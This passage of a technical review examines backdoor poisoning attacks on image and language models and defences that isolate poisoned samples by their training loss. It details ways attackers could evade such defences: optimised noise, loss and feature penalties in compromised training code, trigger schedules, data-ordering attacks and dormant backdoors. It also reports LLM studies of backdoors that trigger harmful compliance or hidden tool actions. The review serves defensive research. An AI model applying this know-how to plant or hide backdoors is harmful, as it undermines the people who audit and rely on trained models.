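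The third reason is that the attacker keeps changing the noise as the surrogate learns during the loop, but the noise is fixed once the dataset is released. Even a victim's model identical to the surrogate can then learn to fit the noisy images like any others. Noise that keeps the loss high may speed this up. In the linear account of faint triggers, the push towards learning the trigger is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target label. If the noise holds p at 0.1 when it would otherwise have been 0.5, the push rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The trigger is still the one feature that all the poisoned images share, so the stronger push may make the model learn it faster. An attacker who ran the training could keep updating the noise or add a term to the loss function.

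Zhu and colleagues' results give some support to the view that the noise failed to slow the new models. Their side branch learned the poisoned samples first, even though the second attack had suppressed this on the surrogate. TR can also fail when its side branch does not learn the trigger early and stably. With the standard side branch, the ASR was 1.33% for WaNet and 1.06% for Dynamic. When Zhu and colleagues made the branch smaller, made it larger or removed its attention mechanism, WaNet's ASR rose to at least 80% and Dynamic's to between 65% and 88%. The larger branch learned Dynamic's trigger quickly, but its confidence left too much weight on the main network. The weaker versions failed because they learned slowly, so a real delay would probably have made TR somewhat less effective.

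### Evidence from other attacks

Noise fitted to a surrogate can affect a newly trained model in other settings. Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, also optimises its poisoned images on a surrogate, but it does so to plant the backdoor, not to slow its learning. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) reports that one version of Sleeper Agent succeeded about 80% of the time, apparently against undefended models, and 31% of the time against the paper's proposed defence. However, Sleeper Agent only has to change what the model does at the end of training, while an attack on loss isolation has to change how the loss falls during training.

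How the surrogate is trained also matters. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes a defence that trains the model to resist poisoning, and reports that attackers who used an ordinary pre-trained surrogate computed the wrong perturbations. The best attack retrained the surrogate with the same defence and settings. The tests described here were fairly mild by that standard. The surrogates for CBD and ASD were trained without the defence, and the surrogate in the second attack on TR had a side branch but none of the penalties that separate the two branches. A defence can pass such a test because the attacker prepared for a different kind of training.

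All of these loss-raising attacks come from people testing their own defences, who had little reason to spend months improving the attacks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who had no defence of their own to test, use a similar min-max objective in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*. Their method, LPS, adds no noise but chooses which images to poison. In each round, the surrogate trains for one epoch, and LPS then picks the images in each class for which adding the trigger and the target label would increase the loss most.

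LPS aims to raise the ASR when few samples are poisoned. The idea is that a model which has learned the trigger on hard images will also respond to it on easy ones. Images chosen with an 18-layer surrogate also worked on a 34-layer model. With 108 poisoned images, or 0.216% of CIFAR-10, LPS gave BadNets an ASR of 76.41%, compared with 62.57% for images chosen at random. With 432 images, it raised Blend's ASR from 89.47% to 97.53%. At the lowest rate, 27 images, it made no real difference.

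This result fits the argument that a higher loss makes the network rely more on the trigger. It also suggests that some kinds of difficulty transfer between networks better than others. Almost any network will find it hard to learn a clear photograph of a cat as an airplane, whereas the effect of fitted noise depends on one network's weights. But the available photographs limit how far choosing harder images can raise the loss, and the improvement in ASR does not show that the poisoned samples kept a high loss for long enough to avoid isolation.

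### Testing the transfer explanation

The most useful missing measurement is the loss on new, undefended models trained on the finished images. Researchers could train several from different random starting points and record the loss AUC at each epoch, along with the final ASR. They would need to compare the results with those for the same trigger without noise and with random noise of the same size. If the optimised noise does not transfer, its loss curve should look like the one for random noise.

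Retraining the surrogate from its original weights, with the noise fixed, would help to separate the possible causes. If the delay returned, the likely problem would be the mismatch between networks. If the loss still fell quickly, the delay must have depended on updating the noise during training. Fitting the noise to several surrogates at once would be another test, since it should help only if the problem is that the noise is specific to one network.

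The tests would also have to include ABL, since Zhang, Gao and Zhu and their colleagues each report results only for their own defence.

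## Controlling the training process to slow the backdoor

An attacker who controls training can keep changing what the model learns from after training starts, unlike one who only releases a poisoned dataset. The attacker doesn't have to run the whole training job to do this. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) put malicious code in the part of a software library that computes the loss. When someone else uses the library to train a model on clean data, the code makes triggered copies of some images during training.

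The code replaces the usual loss with a weighted sum of up to three terms:

α₀ · (loss on the ordinary task) + α₁ · (loss on the triggered copies) + α₂ · (evasion loss).

The optional evasion loss can penalise any quantity that a defence would look for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had in mind the defences of the time, such as those that search a finished model for its trigger. ABL came a year later, but an attacker could use the same loss to penalise the speed gap.

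### A penalty on the loss gap

Let C be the average loss on clean samples and P the average loss on poisoned ones. A simple version of the penalty would have the model minimise

C + P + λ · (C − P)².

This formula is an illustration, and no published attack appears to use it. Differentiating it shows that training pushes P down with strength 1 − 2λ(C − P) and C down with strength 1 + 2λ(C − P). An easy trigger makes P fall first, which widens the gap. Training stops lowering P when the gap reaches 1/(2λ), and raises P if the gap grows beyond that. This limits the gap to about 0.5 if λ is 1, or 0.05 if λ is 10. After that, P falls roughly in step with C. Both can end near zero, so the penalty need not weaken the finished backdoor.

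However, a large λ could hurt clean accuracy. If the poisoned samples fall behind by more than 1/(2λ), the same term makes training raise the loss on clean samples. The averages are also noisy. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 poisoned ones at a 10% poisoning rate and one or two at 1%, so P could easily move by more than 0.05 by chance. Even equal averages do not guarantee evasion, since the samples ABL isolates could still be mostly poisoned.

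Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov faced a related problem in weighting the terms of the loss, because their attacker can't see the data or the model and so can't choose good weights in advance. They used an algorithm that recalculates the weights during training from the gradient of each term. In one test, two triggers made a model that reads two-digit numbers add or multiply the digits instead. The model read numbers without a trigger with 96.04% accuracy when the algorithm set the weights and 94.48% when the weights were fixed and equal. A penalty on the loss gap would add another conflicting objective to balance.

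### Matching features instead of losses

The published penalties act on a network's internal features. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, tested one against their own defence, NONE, which resets neurons that behave almost linearly and removes samples that activate them unusually. With x as a clean image, x̃ as its triggered copy, y and t as their labels and Iᵢ as the features in layer i, the attacker minimises

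L(x, y) + L(x̃, t) + α · Σ (Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(x̃))².

The last term penalizes the network for representing a triggered cat differently from the original cat, while the second trains it to label the triggered cat an airplane. If the two images had identical features in the final layer, the network would have to give them the same label. As a side effect, the penalty should therefore make the network learn the trigger more slowly, at least when α is large.

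The test can't show whether this loss slowed the backdoor, because Wang and colleagues first trained a clean model and then fine-tuned it with the loss, so the network had learned the ordinary classes before it saw a trigger. They also report accuracy and ASR but no loss curves. As they raised α a thousandfold, the ASR without a defence stayed above 99.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.06% to 88.72%. With the NONE defence, the ASR rose from 67.89% at the smallest α to 94.92% at the largest.

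NONE had reduced the ASR to 5.36% with the same type of trigger and network when the attacker only poisoned the data. Some of the difference may come from giving NONE a model that already had a backdoor, because even the smallest penalty produced a high ASR and there was no test with α at zero. The increase from 67.89% to 94.92% is better evidence that the penalty itself mattered.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, used a penalty to pull the features of poisoned texts towards those of clean texts from the target class. This probably speeds up learning of the backdoor rather than slowing it. A poisoned text is easier to label as the target class when its features already resemble that class, so its loss could fall sooner. In their tests on a language model that classifies film reviews, the penalty raised the ASR left after their defence for three of four attacks, with the largest rise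 from 5.81% to 12.28%. The defender in this setting receives a finished model without its training data, and Hu and colleagues don't report losses during training. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) describes a 2021 attack that similarly penalises the distance between clean and triggered samples.

### Starting late or building up gradually

An attacker can also leave the loss unchanged and vary the training data at each stage. The simplest schedule introduces the trigger late. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, their attack code stayed inactive until the ordinary loss dropped below a threshold, which happened after about 60 epochs. The finished model assigned 99% of triggered images to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 65.3%, the same as without the attack.

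Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov delayed the attack to save computing time, since its additional loss terms slow each training step. The result still shows that a network can learn a nine-pixel trigger entirely in the last third of training. It doesn't show that the network learned the trigger slowly, because the network may have picked it up within an epoch of first seeing it. The paper doesn't plot the loss on the triggered copies.

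The attacker could also strengthen the trigger in stages, keeping it faint while the model learns the ordinary classes and making it fully opaque afterwards. By the earlier estimate for faint triggers, twenty epochs at 20% opacity would teach the model less about the trigger than one epoch at full opacity. No published experiment seems to have measured sample losses under a schedule that strengthens the trigger this way.

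In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) gradually increased the poisoning rate while training two models that generate DNA sequences, though for a different purpose. Each trigger was a short DNA motif, and a successful attack made the model continue it with a fixed sequence. No trigger worked until poisoned samples made up about 0.35% of everything the model had seen. One trigger's success rate then rose from 2% at that level to 14% at 0.42% and 100% at 0.69%.

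The aim was to find out how much poison an attack needs. Because the amount of poison and the amount of training rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects, and a constant poisoning rate might give a different threshold. Learning may also have been gradual despite the sharp rise, since the loss on poisoned samples could have been falling for some time before the model began to produce the whole sequence. Koilakos and colleagues don't compare that loss with the loss on clean samples.

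A backdoor can emerge late without a schedule. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studied how backdoors pass from a teacher language model to a student trained to imitate it. With 3% poison, one student's attack success rate rose from near zero at epoch 8 to about 81% at epoch 16. This result also measures only attack success, so the model may have been learning the poisoned samples slowly all along.

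### Changing the order of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied an attacker who controls only which training samples go into each batch and when. Malicious code in the data loader, the operating system or the storage system could do this. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Over an epoch of N batches with learning rate η, the weights change from θ₁ to

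θ₁ − η · Σⱼ gⱼ + η² · Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms,

where gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights and Hⱼ is the curvature of its loss. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on order, because it combines each batch's curvature only with the gradients of earlier batches.

Reordering whole batches based on their loss reduced an 18-layer network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.51% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the images within batches limited the best accuracy to 31% or less, which the network reached in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data. In another test, a one-epoch attack using batches that each contained only one class set training back for more than 90 epochs.

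These attacks slow all learning, whereas removing the speed gap requires slowing only the learning of the trigger. An attacker who only reorders the data has limited room to do that. If each sample appears once per epoch, the model has seen every poisoned image by the end of the first epoch, and the loss on BadNets samples is normally near zero after the second. Putting the poisoned images at the start of each epoch would let later clean batches partly overwrite what the model learned from them, but BackdoorBench found that networks rarely forget a poisoned sample they have learned. To delay learning for longer, the attacker would have to leave poisoned samples out of some epochs.

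Shumailov and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can repeat or omit samples doesn't need poisoned ones. Their attack calculates the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, then looks for untouched training images with a similar combined gradient. They applied it to a 16-layer network after 10 epochs of normal training. With a flag-like trigger covering the whole image, the network assigned 91% of triggered images to the target class if the attacker had access to the model, and 68% if the attacker used a surrogate. Training on triggered images gave over 99%. The results varied widely between target classes, and a trigger made of white lines reached 34% at best.

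Loss isolation would have no poisoned samples to find in this case, since every image is natural and correctly labeled. The attack would therefore evade it without making a trigger slower to learn.

### Fixed datasets and data that arrives over time

An attacker who controls only the training data can't use these schedules if the victim shuffles a fixed dataset before each epoch. Suppose half the poisoned images carry a faint trigger and half a solid one. As with trigger fragments, the model trains on both kinds in the first epoch. It learns the solid trigger quickly and can use that to recognise the faint one.

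Some systems receive their data in instalments. A company may fine-tune its model on new data every month. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. In either case, a malicious contributor could use faint triggers at first and stronger ones later, without controlling anyone else's training.

The available tests don't try to slow the backdoor by controlling training. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) studies models that learn a series of tasks, with an attacker who supplies data for one class in the first task. The backdoor must survive later training, so the attacker wants the model to learn it early and firmly. Wang and colleagues ran a federated test on CIFAR-10 in which four of ten participants were malicious, and measured an attack success rate of 43.23% without a defence. They don't describe a gradual schedule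 or report how quickly the shared model learned the trigger.

A schedule may also matter less in these settings. A model already trained for several rounds recognises most new clean images, so their loss starts low. An image of a cat with the trigger and the label "airplane" starts with a high loss. Loss isolation looks for low-loss images, so it misses this one until the model learns the trigger. In federated learning, the server normally receives no images, so it can't rank them by loss.

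### Backdoors that stay dormant

A low ASR that later rises can also come from a backdoor that the model learned quickly and the attacker then hid. Shin and Park (2024) built such an attack, DeferBad, in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*. The attacker first trains the model on poisoned samples until the backdoor works, then trains some of the layers on triggered images with their correct labels. This suppresses the backdoor but leaves traces of it in the other layers. When the user later fine-tunes the model on clean data, the suppression breaks down.

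| Network and trigger (CIFAR-10) | ASR after poisoning | ASR after hiding | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, BadNets | 97.09% | 0.07% | 94.07% |
| ResNet18, ISSBA | 99.98% | 0.27% | 84.65% |
| VGG16, BadNets | 96.65% | 0.04% | 93.23% |
| VGG16, ISSBA | 99.69% | 0.60% | 48.54% |

The images used in the second stage are cover samples, but they come after the model has learned the trigger, so they can't slow that learning. The loss on the poisoned samples could therefore have fallen as fast as in any BadNets attack.

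Shin and Park found that the revival is not fully reliable, as fine-tuning more layers sometimes left the ASR below 10%. Earlier attacks activated dormant backdoors in other ways. One activates the backdoor when the user fine-tunes the model on data that includes the target class, and others do so when the model's owner removes the influence of certain training samples on request. In DeferBad, the user's fine-tuning data is clean, so ranking it by loss can't reveal the attack.

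### When the defender runs the training

A defender who runs ABL chooses the loss function and the schedule, so any penalty the attacker used in a private training run has no effect. If the attacker supplies a finished model, the defender never sees its early epochs and can't measure its learning speed. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) classes ABL among defences that assume a stronger defender. Wang and colleagues had to relax their own threat model to test their feature penalty, because an attacker who can only poison the data can't alter NONE's training.

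Wang and colleagues also found that an attacker may not need to control training. They tested ABL on a data-only all-to-X attack in which the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one. On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the ASR of ordinary BadNets to 1.66% but left that of the all-to-X attack at 83.48%, compared with 92.00% without a defence. The loss curves in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* suggest that ABL failed because models learn such triggers more slowly. There are no comparable curves for the attacks here that rely on controlling training. Mo and colleagues consider data poisoning generally more harmful because attackers can use it in more situations.

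An attacker could still face ABL if the attacker and the ABL user each control part of the training. With Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's compromised library, the dataset contains no poisoned samples, so the 500 images that ABL isolates would all be clean. A compromised data loader could withhold poisoned samples from training until after ABL has ranked the data at epoch 20. The model would not yet have learned the trigger, so the poisoned samples would probably still have high loss, and the model could learn the trigger during the 60 epochs of normal training that follow. No published work appears to test either combination. Ranking samples by loss is also the wrong way to look for this kind of tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov recommend reviewing every change to training code, and Shumailov and colleagues want developers to be able to prove where the randomness used to choose batches came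 from.

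## Tests on language models

Most of the attacks described so far target image classifiers trained from random weights. Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller labelled dataset, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The trigger in a text attack can be a meaningless word such as "bb", an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or a writing style such as that of the Bible.

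Models usually learn a backdoor trigger faster than the main task, but pretraining can remove this advantage. A pretrained language model already has features that distinguish positive from negative reviews, so fine-tuning only has to connect those features to the labels. Every clean review helps the model learn that connection, while only the poisoned reviews link the trigger "bb" to a label.

### When the main task comes first

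In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, on poisoned film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Clean accuracy rose before the ASR did. They use the term "moderate fitting" for the early period when the model does the main task well but has barely learned the trigger. Their defence keeps training within this period by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate, or a narrow bottleneck that limits how the weights can change. In one setup, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 cut the ASR of a word trigger from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

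Other triggers were harder to stop. With a bottleneck of one dimension, the ASR was still 42.21% for an inserted sentence and 60.86% for the Bible style. The ASR for a trigger based on sentence structure rose from 42.11% at a 10% poisoning rate to 65.90% at 20%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this trigger works better than a single word because it changes the whole sentence.

The order of learning also seems to depend on how rare the poisoned samples are. In a test without a backdoor, the same team mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles to classify by topic. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 1 lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the reviews and 24 points on the news. The effect also occurs with images. When the team fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, it learned the ordinary classes before a patch trigger, which fits the doubts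 that *Secure Transfer Learning* raised about pretrained encoders.

This order is bad for loss isolation. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested ABL on language models with ordinary word and sentence triggers. After one epoch at the usual threshold, 2.1% of the isolated samples were poisoned, and after ten epochs 13.5% were. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in most of the paper's other tests, isolation did worse than random selection after one epoch and better after ten. ABL left ASRs of between 67% and 91%, although these attacks weren't designed to be learned slowly. Having only two classes may also have hurt ABL. A model that guesses between two labels has a loss of 0.69, close to ABL's threshold of 0.5, which leaves little room for the loss on poisoned samples to fall below the loss on clean ones.

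The backdoor can also converge faster than the main task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, found this when they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with word and sentence triggers. They attribute it to networks' tendency to fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. A backdoor is a very smooth function because it gives every triggered input the same answer.

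The two findings may be compatible. In Wu and colleagues' plots, the error on the backdoor fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, while the error on the main task fell gradually. A model can start learning a backdoor late and still learn it in fewer steps than the main task. Loss isolation would then fail if the defender sorted the samples too early but work better later, just as ABL's precision improved later.

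*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses training dynamics to find poisoned samples, including those whose trigger the model learns late. It scores each sample by averaging 1/(1 − p) over the epochs, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. If p is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 in three successive epochs, the score is about 337, whereas a sample at a steady 0.95 scores only 20. Samples with a trigger that the model learns late but with very high confidence therefore still rank near the top. The score finds only some of the poisoned samples, so He and colleagues start from the top 1% and search for others with similar internal features.

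### A honeypot in the lower layers

Tang and colleagues found a clearer speed gap in the network's lower layers. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, with 5% of SST-2 poisoned. On the lower layers, the classifier quickly fitted the poisoned samples (within about 300 steps for the word trigger) but did badly on the clean ones. Lower layers mainly represent words, phrases and grammar, which is enough to detect triggers such as "bb" or biblical phrasing. Judging whether a review is favourable requires the meaning of the sentence, which emerges in higher layers.

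Their defence attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and encourages it to learn the backdoor. In place of cross-entropy, the honeypot minimises

(1 − p^q)/q, with q = 0.5.

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. A sample whose label has a predicted probability of 90% keeps 95% of its gradient, while one at 10% keeps 32%. Training therefore gives more weight to samples the honeypot already fits well, which at this layer are mostly poisoned.

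After the honeypot has trained alone for an epoch, the main classifier starts training too. For each sample, the defence divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss, and skips the sample in the main classifier's training if the ratio is below 0.1. If the main classifier is still at chance, with a loss of 0.69, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.03 and is skipped. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.87 and stays in. As the main classifier learns from clean reviews, its loss on them falls and their ratio rises, which separates the two groups further.

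On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, all four types of trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% without a defence. The honeypot reduced this to 6.56% for a word, 7.71% for a sentence, 20.87% for the Bible style and 22.90% for sentence structure. The reduction depended on how long the honeypot trained before the main classifier started. With a word trigger, the ASR stayed at 100% after 200 steps of this earlier training but was 8.64% after 400.

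### Four attacks on the honeypot

Tang and colleagues then tested attacks meant to shrink the difference in learning speed, using RoBERTa-base and a sentence trigger. They borrowed the methods from Qi and colleagues' work on images. The first attack used the fewest poisoned samples that kept the undefended ASR above 90%. The second left the correct labels on half of the triggered samples (called cover samples). The third put three random words from "I watched a 3D movie" in each poisoned sample and used the whole sentence at test time. The fourth combined all three. These attacks need access only to the data, whereas the feature-matching penalty in the tests of DUP needs more and is not evidence about learning speed.

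| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer poisoned samples | 90.14% | 7.56% |
| Half of the triggered samples correctly labelled | 93.89% | 18.31% |
| Partial trigger in training | 100% | 10.23% |
| All three combined | 91.22% | 24.90% |

Using fewer poisoned samples did not help the attacker. The attack success rate was 7.56%, which is about what a model without a backdoor would show, since the defended model misclassified 7.45% of ordinary test samples in that experiment. The honeypot may have learned a rare trigger more slowly, but it had a full epoch to learn it, and the main classifier also had fewer poisoned samples to learn from.

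The partial trigger helped the attack only slightly, if at all. The ASR of 10.23% is 2.5 points above the result for the ordinary sentence trigger, which varied by about 2 points between runs. Any two three-word fragments of a five-word sentence share at least one word, and nine in ten contain "watched" or "3D". The first layer represents individual words, so the honeypot can learn the trigger from a single word.

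Cover samples had the largest effect of the three methods, but they probably created a weaker conflict here than in Adaptive-Blend. If the attacker picks reviews from both classes, half of the correctly labelled cover samples have the target label. Three-quarters of all triggered reviews then have that label, which would explain why the undefended ASR stayed as high as 93.89%.

A rough calculation suggests why the defence held. With ordinary cross-entropy, a honeypot that responded only to the trigger would settle at a probability of 75% for the target label, a loss of 0.29. The honeypot's own loss function squares the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, which raises the probability to 90% and lowers the loss to 0.11. While the main classifier is guessing, the ratio of the honeypot's loss to its own is 0.11/0.69, or 0.15, and it trains on the poisoned reviews. Once it gives a poisoned negative review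 a 90% probability of being negative, its loss on the "positive" label is 2.3 and the ratio drops to 0.05, so it starts to skip such reviews. With ordinary cross-entropy, this later ratio would have been 0.13, and the poisoned reviews would have stayed in. On this account, cover samples weaken the defence but don't defeat it, because the main classifier learns from some of the poison only early on.

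The experiment is a fairly mild test. Tang and colleagues report only accuracy and ASR, so it is unclear how much each attack slowed the honeypot. Even the combined attack did barely better than an unmodified sentence-structure trigger, which kept an ASR of 22.90%. A stronger test would combine cover samples with a style or sentence-structure trigger, or optimise a trigger to be hard to recognise from the first layer.

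### Defences for larger models

These results come from models that are small by current standards, and later work on larger ones has mostly not tested slow triggers. Wu and colleagues extended their defence to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, used as a text classifier. The defence rescales the updates so that the model learns the main task sooner, and steers training with a few dozen trusted examples. It brought the average ASR below 15% across several datasets, but the attacks used standard word, sentence, structure and style triggers. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examines an even lower layer of the network than the honeypot does, the one that turns words into numbers.

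*BackFlush* (2026) uses learning speed to check finished models instead of training data. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second one faster than a clean model. The test adds an artificial trigger to some probe examples and flags the suspect model if its initial loss on them is lower than a clean model's by more than a set margin. Making the model learn the original backdoor more slowly would not obviously defeat this test, because the test begins after that learning is done. No published study appears to have repeated the four attacks on the honeypot with a model of several billion parameters.

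### How many poisoned documents a large model needs

Research on large language models has focused more on the number of poisoned samples than on how quickly models learn them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

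The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than the poisoning rate in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the ASR. In further pretraining tests, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

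Such low rates would make loss isolation nearly useless even if the model learned the poison first. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words). Isolating 1% of the training data would set aside 2.6 billion tokens, of which at most 0.016% could be poisoned.

The gibberish backdoor poses another problem for a defence that looks for low loss. Each poisoned document ended in several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Because random tokens are unpredictable, a model using that vocabulary could not get its average loss on them much below 12, which is far higher than on ordinary text. The poisoned documents would keep a high loss however well the model had learned the backdoor, though a defender who looked for unusually high losses might find them easily.

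The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier attacks that needed only tens of poisoned samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more to make a 4-billion-parameter model take a hidden action while using software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half the data. The overall training loss didn't show whether a backdoor had worked. Four runs with the same data mix ended with losses within 0.007 of one another, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

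Backdoors that must survive further training can need even more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put about 100 million poisoned tokens into a pretraining set of 100 billion, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. After clean fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string as its trigger produced the attacker's command for only 10.5% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

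Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name "Michael". After training on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in response to requests that didn't contain the name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

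Clarke and colleagues suggest that if the trigger and the task always occur together, the model can't learn which one explains the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task link the behaviour to the trigger. These examples therefore have the opposite effect to cover samples, which show the trigger without the attacker's behaviour. The experiment measured the finished models, not their learning speed, but it shows that a lower poisoning rate need not mean a weaker backdoor.

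## What slower learning costs the attacker

Li and colleagues, who designed ABL, did not expect attackers to evade it without a trade-off. They describe attackers as wanting a trigger that people overlook, few poisoned samples and a high ASR, all at once. Because the model has to learn the trigger from a small share of its training data, they argue that the trigger must be easy to learn. Otherwise, the attack either loses ASR or needs a much higher poisoning rate. Since models learn easy features first, Li and colleagues call fast learning both a fundamental requirement and a major weakness of backdoor attacks, and conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect. Cinà and colleagues similarly treat the backdoor learning slope as a measure of how fast a model learns a backdoor and hence how vulnerable it is.

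Slower learning may not weaken the attack, because ABL ranks the samples at epoch 20 of 100, while the attack only needs the model to learn the trigger by the end of training. If the model learned the trigger at epoch 40, the ranking would miss it and the backdoor could still work almost every time.

ABL's results also fit poorly with the claim that stronger attacks are easier to stop. Without a defence, the weakest of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 was Feature Collision, with an ASR of 88.52%. The next weakest was the Composite Backdoor Attack, which makes its trigger by mixing features of ordinary images. Its ASR was about 90.6%, judging by the average that Li and colleagues report. ABL cut Feature Collision's ASR to 0.08% but left the composite attack's at 29.81%, the highest of the ten. Li and colleagues plot no loss curve for the composite attack, so it is unclear whether the model learned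 it slowly.

### Poisoning fewer images

Lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% removes 94% of the poisoned samples. In Guo and colleagues' tests on undefended models, this barely reduced the attack success rate of their patch, from 100% to 99%, but it reduced the frequency trigger's from 99% to 70% and Adaptive-Blend's from 82% to 51%. Models trained without poison assigned 3%, 6% and 1% of images with these triggers to the target class, so even the weakest attack planted a backdoor. Clean accuracy was 92% or 93% throughout.

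The patch is the clearest counterexample to Li and colleagues' argument. Reducing the number of poisoned images, with nothing else changed, cut the share of patched images that loss isolation caught from 95% to 2% and lowered ASR by one percentage point.

The frequency trigger probably lost more because the attack is clean-label, so the model can classify the poisoned images without using the trigger and is unlikely to learn it from only a few examples. Li and colleagues' tests at 1% poison showed the same difference between attack types. Four attacks that change labels (BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic) kept ASRs of at least 97%. Two clean-label attacks had exceeded 99% at the 10% rate, but at 1% SIG fell to 62.13% and the other, which adds noise to its poisoned images, fell to 54.39%.

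At 10% poison, SIG was among the slowest attacks for the model to learn, whereas the loss on the noise-adding attack fell almost to zero within two epochs. The ASR of both dropped a great deal at a low poisoning rate. In these experiments, whether the attacker changed the labels predicted this drop better than how fast the model learned the trigger. The task also matters. For a clean-label attack on text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports an ASR close to 100% on film reviews with 1% or 2% poison, but only about 60% on hate speech with 10% poison.

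Poisoning less can even help the attacker once a defence is in place. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that with several defences, the attack success rate (ASR) that remained rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell. One of these defences fine-tunes the trained model on a small clean dataset. Before fine-tuning, a model trained with 5% poison classified 99% of that clean data correctly, compared with 92% for a model trained with 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had less to correct in the 5% model, changed its neurons' activity less, and left more of the backdoor in place.

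### Cover samples and the full poison budget

The poisoning rate excludes cover samples, although the attacker must also get them into the dataset. In Qi and colleagues' tests, these samples doubled the number of images the attacker had to plant for Adaptive-Blend and tripled it for Adaptive-Patch. Cover samples are less conspicuous than relabelled images because their labels are correct, but each one still displays the trigger.

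The table compares these drawbacks with the results of loss isolation on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of poisoned images expected in a random sample the same size as the isolated set.

| Attack and study | Poisoned samples | Cover samples | ASR without defence | Poisoned images in ABL's isolated set | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 500 of 500 | 50 |
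| Patch, Guo and colleagues | 2,500 | 0 | 100% | about 2,375 of 2,500 | 125 |
| Patch, Guo and colleagues | 150 | 0 | 99% | 3 of 2,500 | 7 or 8 |
| Frequency, Guo and colleagues | 2,500 | 0 | 99% | about 2,325 of 2,500 | 125 |
| Frequency, Guo and colleagues | 150 | 0 | 70% | 1 or 2 of 2,500 | 7 or 8 |
| Adaptive-Blend, Guo and colleagues | 2,500 | Number not given | 82% | 12 at most, of 2,500 | 125 |
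| Adaptive-Blend, Guo and colleagues | 150 | Number not given | 51% | 0 of 2,500 | 7 or 8 |
| Blend, Qi and colleagues | 150 | 0 | 89.0% | 2 of 500 | 1 or 2 |
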